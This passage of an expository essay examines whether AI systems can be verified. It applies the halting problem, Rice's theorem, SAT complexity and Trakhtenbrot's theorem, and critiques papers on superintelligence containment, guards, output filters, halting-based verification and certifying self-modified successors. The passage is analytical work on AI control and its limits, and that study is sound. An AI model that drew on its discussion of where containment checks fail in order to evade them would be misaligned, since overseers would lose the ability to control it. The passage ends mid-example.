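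A grader with this oracle is never wrong about M's probabilities. But if we ask it about M and then run M, the oracle's coin flip and M's result will agree only half the time. So the oracle avoids the diagonal argument by giving an answer that doesn't help predict the next run.

No ordinary program can replace the oracle, even one that flips coins. If one could, M could contain a copy of that program's code and calculate approximately how likely the program is to answer 1 about M. M could then return 0 if that probability is above one third, and 1 if it is below two thirds, choosing either when both hold. The program should never answer 1 if M returns 0 and always answer 1 if M returns 1, so in either case it is wrong more than a third of the time. This argument doesn't apply to the real oracle, because M can ask it questions but cannot calculate its probabilities.

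*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that a program can at least approximate some reflective oracles, with guesses that eventually converge on the right answers. A user can't generally tell how close the current guesses are. According to the paper, it is also hard to justify assuming that all the programs use the same oracle. A grader based on a reflective oracle would need this assumption to judge any program that also uses one.

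*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to predictors. The possible worlds a predictor considers should include the real one, but the real world may contain copies of the predictor. The paper describes possible worlds as programs that can query an oracle for the predictor's own predictions, and it proves that some oracle answers these queries consistently.

### Logical induction

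In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) gave an algorithm, which an ordinary computer can run in principle, that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as a slow process lists more theorems. They describe each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A *logical inductor* sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits over time.

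Suppose that each day there is a new sentence, "today's price for this sentence is below 30 cents". If the price is below 30 cents, the sentence is true and traders can profit by buying. Otherwise, it is false and they can profit by selling. To avoid repeatedly losing money to these traders, the inductor learns to set prices closer and closer to 30 cents.

Gödel's theorem still applies. If the inductor's theorems come from Peano arithmetic, the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute that sentence. But the probability it assigns on day n to "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds if the limit is 2ⁿ symbols, or any other computable function of n.

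Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. This self-trust is weaker than the reflection principle, but it avoids the paradoxes. Levine suggests that an agent could use a logical inductor's prices to judge how an unfamiliar program will behave before anyone has found a proof.

The main limitation is that nearly all of these guarantees concern what happens eventually. They do not limit the error on any particular day, when a grader may have to accept or reject a program. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" and note that it does not make decisions or choose what to think about.

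More recent work on tiling concerns agents that choose actions by their expected benefits. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes an earlier paper's assumption that an agent knows exactly what its future self will choose. If the agent's estimate of the value of those choices is off by at most ε, its comparison between keeping its code and changing it is also off by at most ε. To rule out harmful changes completely, the agent must learn to predict its future choices with an error that shrinks to zero, whichever change it considers. The result doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to do this.

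None of these proposals has produced a general method for approving successors. According to the research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, the Löbian obstacle is one of many reasons current alignment research does not rely on systems that verify themselves by proof.

### Proof assistants that check their own checkers

A *proof assistant* is a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. The *kernel* is the part that does the checking. In Rocq (known as Coq until 2025) and Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type, so the kernel is a type checker.

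The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, defines the rules of Rocq inside Rocq. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used it to write a type checker for most of Rocq's kernel and proved, in Rocq, that the checker follows those rules. They left out the module system and one form of polymorphism. They wrote the checker because people had been finding about one critical bug a year in the existing kernel. Later work proved that the checker is also complete, meaning it accepts every program the rules allow.

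The proof assumes that every well-typed program finishes. The checker relies on this because it compares types by running the programs inside them. If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption about itself. A proof of a contradiction would be a program whose type has no possible results, so it could never finish with a result. If every program finishes, no such proof exists and Rocq is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system like Rocq cannot prove its own consistency. Sozeau and colleagues therefore added the assumption as an axiom. They also assumed some properties of the test Rocq uses to reject recursive programs that might not finish.

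MetaRocq proves that the checker's code matches the rules, and assumes that the rules are sound. A user who accepts the rules no longer has to look for bugs in thousands of lines of code. However, Rocq's existing kernel checked the proof, and a serious enough bug in that kernel could have caused it to accept a flawed proof.

Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a type checker for Lean written in Lean, whereas Lean's official kernel is written in C++. In a 2024 paper, Carneiro reported that Lean4Lean could check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and took 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro had also begun to prove that the new checker follows Lean's rules, but had not finished. Even without that proof, a second checker is useful because it may reject a faulty proof that the first one accepted because of a bug.

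Neither checker can show that Lean's rules are consistent. Carneiro argued in 2019 that they are, using set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. That argument relies on assumptions that Lean itself cannot prove, as Gödel's theorem requires.

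## What changes when time and memory are limited

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem are about programs that can use unlimited time and memory. Real computers have limited memory and limited time to run. Under such limits, a single program can in principle determine whether any given program finishes. The diagonal argument still applies, but it now shows how much time or memory a grader needs.

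### Machines with finite memory

Suppose N bits record everything about a computer's current state, including its place in the program. The computer then has at most 2ᴺ different states. If it receives no further input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next. So if it runs for 2ᴺ steps without stopping, it has been in some state twice and will repeat the same steps forever. A grader can therefore decide whether a program finishes by running it for 2ᴺ steps.

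A grader can often decide sooner by comparing the program's states. On the list 4, 7 with x = 7, the stuck version of `Find` begins its second pass in the same state as its first, because i is still 0, so the grader can reject the program after one pass.

Without such a shortcut, the method works only for tiny memories. A 30-bit memory has about a billion states, which take about a second to step through at a billion steps a second. At that speed, stepping through the states of a 100-bit memory would take 40 trillion years. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 41 billion digits.

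The contrary program d runs the grader G on its own source and does the opposite of G's verdict. If d has only N bits of memory, it has to fit G into those N bits, but G needs space for a copy of d's memory and a counter that goes up to 2ᴺ. So d runs out of memory before G reaches a verdict, and G can judge d correctly when it runs on a larger computer. No correct grader can need much less than N bits, because d would then have room to run it and reverse its verdict.

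The memory limit must be fixed in advance, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that questions about finite structures of every size can be undecidable. Limiting only the length of programs doesn't help much. Rosko (2026) notes in *The Solver's Paradox for SAT* that a computer-checked proof has settled which five-state Turing machines halt, but that whether some six-state machines halt is an open problem similar to the one about the halve-or-triple process.

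### Finishing within t steps

A grader G can determine whether a program finishes within t steps by running it for t steps, as an interpreter with fuel does. Suppose t is a million, and a program d runs G to check whether d itself finishes within t steps, then does the opposite of G's answer.

Suppose G needs ten steps to simulate one step of d. After a million steps, d is still waiting for G's answer. G answers no after about ten million steps, and d then stops. This answer is correct because d did not finish within a million steps.

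A much faster grader would be wrong. If G answered no after a thousand steps, d would stop long before the limit. In general, let g be the number of steps G takes on this question, and c the number d needs to obtain its source and act on the verdict. The answer yes is always wrong, because d then loops. The answer no makes d stop after g + c steps, so it is right only if

$$g + c > t$$

If c is 2,000, a grader that is always right must run for at least 998,000 steps on d, so it can't be much faster than running d for the full million steps.

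These steps are counted in the language that d uses. A grader on a computer a thousand times faster can still answer before d has taken a million steps, because d has to run its own copy of G on the slower machine.

For many other programs, a grader needs far fewer than t steps. Meyer and Ritchie's limit for the Loop program that doubles a number is eight times the input, so a grader can tell from the program's text alone that it finishes within eight billion steps on an input of one billion.

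### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the *time hierarchy theorem* in 1965. It concerns time limits that grow with the length n of the input. In its modern form, let f and g be two such limits with

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{f(n)\log f(n)}{g(n)} = 0$$

where g is a function that a program can compute within about g(n) steps. Then a Turing machine can decide some yes-or-no question within about g(n) steps, but no Turing machine can decide it within about f(n) steps. For example, machines can decide some questions in about n³ steps but not in about n².

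The proof uses a program like d. A slightly slower program can determine by simulation what a program does on its own text within a certain time. The logarithm accounts for the extra time one fixed machine needs to simulate any other. A similar theorem for memory does not need the logarithm.

A grader with somewhat more time than the programs it judges can therefore find out what they do within their time limit by running them, while a grader with much less time must be wrong about some of them. More generally, a generator with much more computing power than the grader may be able to produce bad outputs that the grader cannot recognise.

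### Checking every input

A time limit makes single runs easy to judge, but the all-inputs task may still need an enormous number of runs. A program that takes L bits of input has 2ᴸ possible inputs. If x and the list entries in `Find` are each between 0 and 15, each needs four bits, so L is 20 for a list of four entries and 200 for a list of 49.

| | L = 20 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 1,048,576 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
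| Time at a billion runs a second | about a millisecond | about 5 × 10⁴³ years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more bits in the same time.

A tester who can only run the program has no shortcut, but a grader that also reads the program's text may find one, as Ma and colleagues' verifier does for `Find`. Whether every program has such a shortcut is closely related to the P versus NP problem, which is unsolved.

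That problem concerns two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in *P* if some program answers it in *polynomial* time, meaning within a fixed power of the input length, such as n². It is in *NP* if every yes answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this version of `Find` go wrong on some 200-bit input within a million steps?" is in NP because the evidence is the input itself, which a program can check with one run. If P equals NP, then every question in NP has a program that answers it in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

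Some NP problems are *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time program for one of them would give polynomial-time programs for everything in NP. The standard example is *3-SAT*. Its input is a list of clauses such as

$$x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3$$

which requires that x₁ be true, x₂ be false or x₃ be true. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies every clause. There are 2ⁿ assignments.

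### Young's model of self-verification

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) gives a simple model of an AI system checking whether it has interpreted its own rules correctly, and proves that the resulting decision problem is NP-complete. In the model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints determine which combinations are allowed. The system must decide whether a statement about its own terms and constraints is true.

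Young's example has three terms:

- "Helpful" means either giving users what they request or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data externally or not recording conversations.

If "helpful" means giving users what they request, "privacy" cannot mean keeping no record of conversations, because good answers require that record. If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints: the four in which "helpful" means serving users' best interests, and the one in which every term has its first meaning.

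To prove that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, Young turns any 3-SAT formula into such a set of rules. Each variable becomes a term, and its values true and false become the term's two meanings. Each clause becomes a constraint, so the clause above requires the first term to have its "true" meaning, the second its "false" meaning, or the third its "true" meaning. The statement that some interpretation of its own terms satisfies all its constraints is true exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The problem is also in NP, because anyone can verify a proposed interpretation by checking each constraint.

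None of this difficulty comes from self-reference. If we replace "my terms" and "my constraints" with "these terms" and "these constraints", the question is still 3-SAT, and a different system judging the same rules would face the same problem. The statement doesn't mention the grader's verdict, so it has a correct answer that doesn't change when the grader replies.

The proof also concerns finding an interpretation, not checking one. Once a system has chosen an interpretation, it can quickly check whether that interpretation satisfies the constraints. Passing the check shows only that the rules are consistent under that interpretation, not that their author intended it.

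Young also asks whether all allowed interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety, which is closer to this second concern. Young conjectures that answering this is harder than finding one interpretation. In the example, the five allowed combinations differ on all three terms, so the rules don't settle any term's meaning. Young suggests that a system in this position should stop or ask a person what the rules mean.

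The example is easy to solve, and would still be easy with thousands of terms, because programs can quickly solve any set of constraints that each link only two terms. The problem becomes NP-complete when constraints can link three terms. Young therefore recommends writing rules that overlap as little as possible, so that each choice of meaning determines the next and no search is needed.

### Do fast answers show incomplete checking?

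NP-completeness describes how a problem's difficulty grows with input size, and sets no minimum time for any one input. For any particular system, it therefore doesn't support Young's argument that a system cannot be checking its rules completely if it answers complex questions about them as quickly as people expect. A computer can try all eight combinations in the example in far less than a second. With 20 terms, it can still quickly try all of the combinations, of which there are about a million.

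Larger sets of rules may be easy too, since practical SAT solvers often handle formulas with many variables quickly, although some formulas take them exponential time. Developers can also search for an allowed interpretation once and store it before releasing a system. The system then only has to look it up or check it when it answers a user.

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model criticises answers according to written principles. One of its instructions is to identify ways in which a response is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. Young compares this instruction to a SAT problem with seven parts per clause. But the response is already written, so the model can consider the seven faults one at a time. Each may be hard to judge, but the model doesn't need to search through combinations.

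Young responds to arguments based on typical cases by saying that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers look for inputs on which a check fails. This is a good reply if attackers can add constraints, for example in a long and convoluted prompt. If the rules are fixed, an attacker can't make them harder to interpret consistently.

A weaker version of Young's claim does follow. If P and NP are different, no system can decide every set of rules correctly in polynomial time.

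The condition is necessary because nobody has proved that 3-SAT needs more than polynomial time. A journal article claimed to prove that SAT takes exponential time and therefore that P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that the article's argument makes an unjustified assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

### Faster algorithms for 3-SAT

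Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that 3-SAT needs fully exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas with n variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose proof a computer checked, and Anthropic then published another. Lance Fortnow explained the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

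$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows, so for every positive c, the running time is below 2ᶜⁿ once n is large enough. Mathematicians write such a time as 2^o(n).

This applies directly to Young's problem, which has one variable for each term. NP-completeness is therefore no longer a reason to expect such a problem to take fully exponential time. But the new running time is still far above polynomial, and P versus NP remains open. In November 2026, Computational Complexity reported that Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications, but that result doesn't settle P versus NP.

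The difficulty of 3-SAT may be only slightly less than exponential. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend returning to a hypothesis from 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with this. Many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under the 1990 hypothesis, with slightly weaker bounds.

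The new algorithms are also useless in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that Anthropic's algorithm begins to beat the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT at about 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables. Majdoddin's improvements reduced this to about 2 to the power 8.6 billion. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write down such a formula. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers use.

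The algorithms also don't give a faster general way to check a program on all its inputs. Turning that task into 3-SAT normally means adding variables for the intermediate steps of the run. A program with 200 bits of input can then become a formula with many thousands of variables, and an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps may need longer to solve it than trying all 2²⁰⁰ inputs would. Fortnow gives the same reason why the result brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network, because the natural way to express connectedness needs about n log n variables.

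### A solver written in its own language

Rosko's *Solver's Paradox for SAT* shows that a small language cannot evaluate all its own expressions. It does not prove that SAT is hard, though its name may suggest this. The language's expressions read bits of their input and combine them with "and", "or" and "not". They can also copy their input and test whether some extra input, called a *witness*, makes another expression true. Every expression is either true or false on every input, so none runs forever. But any expression meant to evaluate all expressions of the language is wrong about at least one of them, as with Loop programs.

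Rosko connects this with SAT through *verifiers*, expressions that accept a claim if some witness supports it. For any verifier v that makes no queries about witnesses, there is an expression meaning "v does not accept this claim", and a logical formula no larger than v that is satisfiable exactly when v accepts that claim. So v accepts a false claim if the formula is satisfiable, and fails to accept a true one otherwise. For example, a verifier that accepts every claim also accepts "this verifier does not accept this claim", which is false.

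The claim is decidable, unlike many questions about programs that may run forever. A program outside the language can find out which mistake v makes by trying every assignment to the formula's variables, of which there are at most 2 to the power of v's size.

Rosko also wrote this kind of brute force inside the language. For any n, one expression correctly judges every expression of at most n bits, but it is at least 3ⁿ⁺¹ − 3 bits long, which is over ten billion bits for n = 20. It is wrong about an expression six bits longer than itself, so judging that one correctly takes a still larger expression. Rosko proves that any expression that correctly judges all expressions of up to n bits must be at least (n − 4)(n + 2) bits long, or 352 bits for n = 20. Whether one of length polynomial in n exists is an open question.

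As Rosko explains, the result separates a language's expressions from the task of evaluating the whole language, as a hierarchy theorem does. It doesn't separate SAT from the problems that programs can solve in any given amount of time. The proof works unchanged if the language can consult any oracle, and Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that no proof with this property can settle P versus NP.

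## Published arguments that AI systems cannot be verified

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem rule out a perfect grader for all programs. Some researchers conclude from this that nobody can verify advanced AI systems, or that people can verify only restricted kinds of systems. Each of their arguments needs a further premise to apply a result about programs in general to AI systems, and most of the dispute is about those premises.

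### A program that does harm if another program finishes

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine would require a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes and reports whether running R on D would harm humans. A second procedure would then block the harmful runs and allow the rest.

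To show that no such procedure exists, they assume an operation HarmHumans that harms people and takes a finite time. For any Turing machine T and input I, their program HaltHarm has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans.

The first step harms nobody, because a Turing machine by itself has no effect on the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T finishes:

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\mathrm{HaltHarm},(T,I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

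No working `Harm` procedure exists, because it would solve the halting problem. The proof is correct and resembles the standard proof of Rice's theorem, with `HarmHumans` in place of the correct `Find`.

Alfonseca and colleagues add that approximate methods would, at best, leave a small but positive error rate. The theorem doesn't imply this for the most dangerous errors, those that allow harmful runs. If a grader blocks every run it can't prove harmless, and its proofs are right, its only errors will be blocking harmless runs.

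### Can simulate, or will do harm

The theorem covers all programs together, so it doesn't show that any particular machine is hard to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its language includes HarmHumans. They then treat the machine as if it could be any program, including HaltHarm.

If a machine ran HaltHarm on every pair T and I that it received, nobody could decide in general which inputs were dangerous, even though the machine would be a single, known program. But a machine that can simulate every Turing machine need not behave this way. For example, a program could take T and I, simulate T on I and print the result, without containing any call to HarmHumans. This program satisfies the assumption about simulation, and anyone can see from its text that it never runs HarmHumans.

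*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus, argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. The printing program above does behave in an undecidable way, since no procedure can determine for every T and I whether it will finish, but it is still easy to decide whether it calls HarmHumans.

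The theorem also concerns predictions made before the program runs. A guard could let HaltHarm run and stop it when it reaches HarmHumans, without determining whether T finishes. This works because HarmHumans is an explicit operation that the guard can recognise. Suppose instead that the machine sends T to another computer, where some harm will follow if T finishes. The guard would then have to solve the halting problem to classify the message correctly. It could block every program that it can't show to be harmless, but this would block some harmless messages too.

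### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

Many press reports presented the paper as a proof that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have even proved an operating system correct. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can prove Pythagoras' theorem.

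The same dispute appears in *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, a forum question about whether Rice's theorem makes thought experiments in which one agent reads another's source code impossible. One reply points out that the theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving a property of a specific program, and a co-author of the Cambridge response adds that the questioner's reasoning would rule out proving anything about any program. An agent can use another's source code without contradicting the theorem. For example, FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects, so it doesn't have to classify every opponent correctly.

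CSER also argues that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. But designers of AI agents often want systems that do. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) cites a classification in which the most autonomous agents write and run their own code. However, a system that runs arbitrary code isn't necessarily unverifiable, as the printing program shows. Its designers can prove a limit on what the code can affect without predicting what it will do.

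According to the response, writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This may be true of most code that engineers write, though the halve-or-triple process takes only a few lines. This claim is less reassuring for trained networks, because nobody writes their numerical settings by hand or chooses them to make proofs easy. CSER accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and calls this a potentially great source of risk.

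Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a different objection, that Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, while whether a program is contained may also depend on how it computes. For example, a program could write a secret in its memory, where anyone watching could read it, then erase it and return the same output as a harmless program. Intelligence may also depend on speed, since people might not have called ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether a procedure could recognise contained or intelligent machines.

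This is a good objection to one part of the 2021 paper, where Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that we may be unable to tell when superintelligent machines have arrived. It is weaker against the HaltHarm proof, because that proof uses the halting problem directly and works whenever running T does no harm by itself, even if harm depends on more than the program's output. A property can depend on a program's text and still be undecidable. "Contains a comment and finishes on every input" is an example, because anyone can add a comment to a program without changing whether it finishes.

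### Are verifiable programs too weak?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that particular programs can still be verified. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that engineers have used it for train scheduling. But they say such classes cannot be useful for containing superintelligence. They expect a superintelligent machine to use a *Turing-complete* language (one that can express every computable function), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, because it would need all this to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

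This answer is a judgement about existing techniques, and the theorem does not support it. Part of it depends on confusing a language with the programs people write in it. One can write the correct `Find` in a Turing-complete language and prove that it works on every list. The language also contains programs that nobody can classify, but they don't affect that proof.

Requiring every program to finish is also less restrictive than the answer suggests. Meyer and Ritchie's Loop programs, which always finish, can do nearly all the arithmetic found outside computability theory. Any other program will finish if its designers add a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps. A plan for controlling an epidemic has to arrive before some deadline, so a high enough step limit wouldn't rule out any usable plan. A system can therefore be useful without being able to run forever, although the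 limit doesn't show that its plans are safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with the search for *busy beavers*, the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, the best five-state machine then known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and no one knew whether about 40 others ever stop. They argued that a superintelligent machine, with far more states, should be harder to judge. A computer-checked proof has since settled which five-state machines stop, though no procedure can do this for machines of every size. The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. A machine with a million states that moves one square to the right in each state and then stops is much easier to understand than some machines with six.

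Their strongest point is about the state of the world, which would be a problem even if every program were easy to analyse.

### One program in an open-ended world

A commenter on *radical intuitionistic rundumschlag*, a forum post about constructive logic, gives the standard reply that we only have to judge the programs we build. The commenter then asks whether the post is really about a different problem, proving that one specific AI is aligned in all possible states of the world.

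The post distinguishes two claims. Let C(s, a) mean that action a is acceptable in state s, and let π be a policy that chooses an action in each state. The claims are

$$\forall s\,\exists a\; C(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists \pi\,\forall s\; C(s,\pi(s))$$

If a policy has to be a program, there may be no single policy that finds an acceptable response in every situation, even when every situation has one. For example, suppose each situation is a program and its input, and the acceptable response is to say correctly whether the program finishes. A correct answer always exists, but no program can give it in every case.

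The usual next step is to consider only some states and a simpler standard. According to the post, designers must then justify these restrictions by showing that the simpler problem still captures what they meant by alignment. This objection is fair, and it is much more serious for AI systems than for `Find`, whose inputs are lists and whose specification has three short clauses that most people would accept.

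"Do not harm humans" is much less precise. Alfonseca and colleagues assume someone has turned it into a precise set of rules. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harming them. Leben also asks how likely harm must be before a machine should avoid an action, since almost any action could lead to harm.

Even with a precise definition of harm, proving that a system is harmless would require predicting the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a forum article, points out that we have nothing like complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. If we did, it would still be hard for software to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. A proof can show that a program writes files to only one folder, because people designed the rules the computer follows. A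 proof that nobody will ever use those files to hurt someone would need a model of people, and would be only as good as that model.

A device that solved the halting problem would not define harm or supply the missing data, so these difficulties need evidence that the theorems can't provide. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that the computational limits don't make every restricted system hard to verify. It uses them only to argue against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions.

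### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues think that people can build verifiable AI systems by designing them to halt. They assume there is a *judge*, a program that decides whether a model's output is acceptable for a given input. They then ask whether a verifier could take any model and determine whether the judge would accept the model's output on every input.

The proof that no verifier can correctly decide, for every model, whether all its outputs are acceptable uses the construction of program d, with the judge in place of a specification. A model runs the verifier on its own code. If the verifier approves the model, the model gives an unacceptable output on at least one input. Otherwise, it gives only acceptable outputs.

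Their remedy is to build models from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties. They particularly want every model to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. A language model normally stops when it produces an end marker, but it might never produce one, so developers also limit the number of steps. An agent that calls the model in a loop can still run forever unless the loop has its own limit.

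Melo and colleagues claim that if halting is decidable for a system, other properties such as alignment are decidable. This is true if the system has finitely many possible inputs. If each input has L bits, a grader can run the model and the judge on all 2ᴸ inputs, and every run will finish.

The claim is false if inputs can be any length, for the same reason that no grader can decide which Loop programs always return 0. A model could simulate a Turing machine M for one step per character of its prompt, and return an unacceptable output only if M halts within those steps. This model always halts, but all its outputs are acceptable if and only if M never halts.

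A counter that stops every run after the same number of steps k makes the model halt and also leaves it only finitely many different runs, because it can read at most k symbols in k steps. If the judge has a fixed limit as well, a grader can in principle check every case. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter over the whole run as one way to make an agent halt, and their claim is true with these limits. It doesn't apply to the model that simulates M, because that model's running time grows with its prompt.

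Checking every possible input is still infeasible for a language model. If it has a vocabulary of 50,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ inputs as an example of a tractable limit. That covers inputs of only ten eight-bit characters, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 38 million years. They also suggest that a grader could check regions instead of individual inputs, because many networks behave linearly within each of a finite number of regions. But a large network can have an enormous number of regions.

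They also propose a utility function that subtracts a penalty for running time. The penalty eventually exceeds any possible reward, so a system that maximised this function would stop. However, the paper addresses the problem that a trained system may not pursue the objective its designers specified, so they can't rely on the system to pursue this one. A counter outside the model doesn't depend on the model's goals, and neither does their output filter, which replaces any answer the judge rejects.

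### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that halting on finite hardware is not enough to make an AGI's alignment verifiable. The argument uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

A *finite structure* is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as some computers and the relation "is connected to". A *first-order sentence* describes a structure using "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "for some object". An example is "every computer is connected to some computer". A program can check this sentence for any given finite network by going through its computers. *Trakhtenbrot's theorem* is that no program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

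The proof represents a run of a Turing machine M as a structure whose objects stand for moments in time and squares on the tape. The structure's relations record the machine's state, its position and the symbol on each square at each moment. One can then write a sentence that means "M starts correctly, follows its instructions at every step and eventually halts". If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true; otherwise, the sentence is false in every finite structure. So a program that could decide which sentences are true in all finite structures could determine whether M halts by checking the negation of this sentence.

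Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a grader can use exhaustive search to decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but argues that general AI needs a guarantee for all finite hardware configurations, because a system that modifies itself might produce any of them.

A self-modifying system on a single, sealed computer doesn't need such a guarantee. The system's code is part of the computer's N bits of memory, so rewriting the code only moves the computer from one of its 2ᴺ states to another. A grader that follows these states therefore covers every possible self-modification, although this is practical only for tiny memories. The argument is more relevant to a system that can keep acquiring hardware, because its memory has no fixed limit.

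Even then, the designers need only one guarantee that holds for every memory size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a procedure that decides every sentence, but people can still prove many particular sentences for all finite structures, just as they can prove things about particular programs. For example, a short induction proves that every finite queue with at least one person in it has a last person, and one proof about `Find` covers lists of all lengths.

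Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking a single finite structure can take too long. The argument uses *PSPACE*, the class of questions that programs can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita states that if P and PSPACE are different, some specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and a procedure can be sub-exponential without being polynomial, like the 3-SAT algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. As with Young's model, a worst-case result also doesn't show that any particular system is hard to check.

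### Certifying the next version

Gumbau Mezquita then considers whether a grader can determine in advance that a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself. The paper represents self-modification as a rule Φ that takes the number of the current program and returns the number of the next one. The theorem assumes that:

- what the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes;
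- a program that never returns anything is unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too;
- at least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide for every program whether Φ leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. The proof is correct. Keeping the same status is a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

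The paper concludes that no procedure can decide whether the next version of a program known to be safe will also be safe. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows, where "safe" means finishing on every input. The rule for producing the next version keeps the program's behavior on input 0 and makes it run forever on all other inputs. The next version is therefore never safe, and a procedure that always answers "unsafe" is always right. What no procedure can decide is whether the current version is safe, but the conclusion only covers programs already known to be safe.

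The conclusion is true with other rules. Suppose each version can print the text of some program T but never runs it, and the rule produces a new version that runs T and then does harm. The current version is harmless, and the next one is harmless exactly when T never finishes. No procedure can decide for every T whether the next version is harmless.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a further claim, that a grader can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A simple example contradicts this. Let "safe" again mean finishing on every input, and let the rule be:

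1. Run the current program on 0, and loop forever if the result is 0.
2. Otherwise, run the current program on the actual input and return the result plus 1.

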